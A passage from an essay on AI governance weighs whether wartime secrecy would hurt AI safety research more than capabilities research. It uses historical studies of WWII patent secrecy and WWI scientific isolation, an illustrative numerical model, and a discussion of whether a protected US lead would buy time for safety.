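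The study shows that secrecy can hurt technical progress, which counts against the fourth premise. But the contractors' secret inventions lost no detectable influence on later ones, perhaps because the contractors could ask permission to share them, especially with military suppliers. A frontier AI company working for the Pentagon would resemble those contractors, while university groups and small nonprofits, which do much of the outside safety research, would resemble the companies that lost most. AI startups with no government customer would suffer too, so some capabilities research would disappear along with the safety research.

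The secrecy orders' effect on invention as a whole is unclear. The technologies with the most orders were growing quickly before the war and kept growing quickly after it, and Gross had no clean comparison group to show how fast they would have grown without the orders.

### Science divided by the First World War

When war broke out in 1914, scientists on each side lost touch with the other's work. Journals arrived late or not at all, and organizers canceled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this split to estimate how much scientists depend on foreign discoveries. They followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 through their papers in 160 leading journals.

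The flow of knowledge between enemy countries nearly stopped. The share of citations to recent research from enemy countries fell by about 85% relative to the share to recent research from home. Scientists kept citing enemy papers from before the war, so hostility does not explain the drop. They probably had not seen the newer work.

Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on enemy research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to the most important research were to work from the enemy side, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 33% relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists had been among the most dependent, and the estimates imply that they published about 55% fewer papers than they would have if they had relied only on research from home.

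Output fell about twice as much for scientists who lost access to the top 1% of research as for those who lost access to the top 3% or 5%, and it fell most for the most productive scientists. The fields that had depended on enemy research had not caught up by 1930. They also produced less Nobel-nominated work and fewer new concepts that later appeared in patents.

War disrupts research in many ways, so the economists checked other explanations. Their results held when they allowed for deaths and fighting in each country, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas.

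Output fell by a third or more in some fields when scientists lost access to a small number of excellent papers, even though they kept their jobs and laboratories. This is the best evidence that secrecy could badly slow capabilities research. AI companies also build on foreign work, including methods published by DeepSeek. If a war with China led both countries to stop publishing, American capabilities researchers would lose access to some of the best ideas in their field.

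Science was open before the First World War split it in 1914, but frontier AI companies already hide many of their best methods from each other, so they have adapted to missing part of the top 1%. Safety research is still more like the open science that the war interrupted, so it might suffer more from a similar split.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. The numbers in it are made up for illustration.

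Suppose a field produces 100 useful results a year. Call *s* the share that depends on people or findings that secrecy would cut off. The remaining 100 × (1 − *s*) results survive untouched. Some of the outside contribution still gets in, for example because officials clear an outsider or release a paper. Call that fraction *t*. The share of the field's output that survives is then:

1 − *s*(1 − *t*)

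For example, if secrecy threatens 20 of the 100 results (*s* = 0.2) and half of those get through anyway (*t* = 0.5), 90 survive. The table compares two sets of guesses.

| | *s* | *t* | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety depends more on outsiders** | | | |
| Capabilities | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Safety | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| **Capabilities depends more on outsiders** | | | |
| Capabilities | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
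| Safety | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

Under the upper guesses, capabilities research loses a tenth of its output and safety research loses almost half, so the argument's conclusion holds. The conclusion reverses under the lower guesses, which would fit a world where new training methods came mainly from foreigners and open papers, most safety research happened inside the companies, and officials released half of the safety research done elsewhere.

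Under the model's upper guesses, officials would have to use a safety exemption to let through about 83% of the outside contribution, instead of 20%, for safety research to keep 90% of its output. If they let through half of that contribution, safety research would keep 70%.

War would also bring money. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion. If wartime funding doubled the output of capabilities research and added nothing for safety, then under the lower guesses capabilities research would produce 1.04 times as much as before the war, and safety research would produce 0.85 times as much. Secrecy alone would favor safety research, but the added funding would reverse that advantage.

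The formula probably understates the damage in some cases because it treats each result as separate. American biochemists relied on enemy research 26 percentage points more than biologists did, but their relative output fell by 33%. Researchers who lose a key finding may also lose the results they would have built on it.

### What the evidence suggests about *s* and *t*

For capabilities research, *s* is probably low because companies already keep many results secret from each other, and automation should lower it further. But raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.4 to allow for the large number of foreign researchers would cut the surviving share from 0.90 to 0.80, and losing Chinese papers in a war would cut it again. The experience of Gross's contractors suggests that *t* could be high for companies inside a government program, because officials have a reason to let useful military knowledge reach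 them.

For safety research, *s* is harder to estimate. Outsiders found emergent misalignment and the jailbreak strings that worked across several companies' models, and others tested and extended those findings. But companies may keep many of their findings private, so the published record may overstate outsiders' contribution. The value of *t* depends mostly on the government's choices. Clearing a few METR auditors would preserve some independent testing, but it would not replace the researchers who find problems nobody asked them to look for.

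Better estimates could come from counting how many of the methods in companies' safety reports on new models came from outside the company, then doing the same for their technical papers on training. Companies could also report how many of their safety and capabilities staff are foreign nationals. If foreign nationals were much more common on the capabilities teams, a citizens-only rule would slow capabilities research more than safety research.

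The degree of secrecy matters too. If the government kept only methods and weights secret and companies kept selling their models, outsiders could still experiment on them, and safety research might keep most of its *t*. Capabilities researchers would lose their informal contacts, and the two fields might suffer about equally. A closed project would probably be closer to the table's upper guesses, because outsiders would have no model to study while the project attracted money, chips and the best cleared engineers. The premise is weakest in the first months of a war, when clearances would be slow and foreign staff would leave both kinds of team at once.

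### Would a protected lead buy time for safety?

Some defenders of secrecy accept that it would slow safety research but argue that it would still make the world safer. If spies could not steal American methods and models, the United States would keep a larger lead over China. It could then slow down at the most dangerous stage of development and spend the extra months on safety. Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the laboratories partly for this reason.

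*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, examines the closely related idea that the United States and its allies should merge their efforts to build AGI. Forethought accepts the basic argument that a country far ahead has less reason to race, so a faster American project could slow down later. Merging the companies' computing power would speed up the project, and a single project would probably be harder to steal from.

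Forethought doubts, however, that a single American project would widen the lead over China. China might respond by merging its own laboratories and trying harder to steal from the project. It might also try to slow the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan. The project could lose time to bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. Even with a larger lead, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause, because they would have justified the project as a way to beat China.

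Competition between companies also does some good for safety, because it gives them reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their competitors. Merging them into one closed project would remove those reasons. Forethought judged the overall effect of merging very unclear and tentatively guessed it would be bad, mainly because one project would concentrate too much power. It called the analysis a rough note, and it was writing about peacetime. In a war, China would already be doing everything it could to steal from or slow American laboratories, so a merger might provoke it less than it would in peacetime.

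We can combine the argument about lead time with the model above. Suppose the United States is two months ahead if research stays open, and secrecy would make that six months. If safety research under secrecy runs at 0.52 of its normal rate, six months of it are worth about three months of open research, which is more than the two months available without secrecy. At that rate, secrecy helps only if it nearly doubles the lead. This calculation favors secrecy because it ignores the safety research lost before the pause and assumes that the project spends its whole lead on safety.

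The lead might also be short. Estimates of the Chinese lag during the code-breaking pause ranged from 90 days to about a year, and secrecy rarely delays a discovery that several groups are close to making. In 1939, teams in three countries measured the neutrons released by fission within weeks of each other. Within about a year and a half of the discovery of fission, officials or scientists in at least five countries had begun looking into its military uses. Keeping model weights secret should protect a lead better, since a rival that cannot steal them must pay to train its own model.

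A government must also know that it is ahead. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy's campaign claimed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. Intelligence from secret flights over Soviet territory suggested otherwise, but his opponent, Richard Nixon, could not reveal it. If Chinese AI research were also secret, American officials might overestimate it, and nobody outside the government could correct them.

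The Manhattan Project's scientists had raced to beat Germany to the bomb, but by the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos when he learned this. Almost everyone else stayed, and the work sped up. Officials had a reason to continue because Japan was still fighting, but they did not use their lead to proceed more cautiously. An AI project's leaders would face the same temptation to press on, unless Congress had already given an independent board the legal power to stop the next training run.
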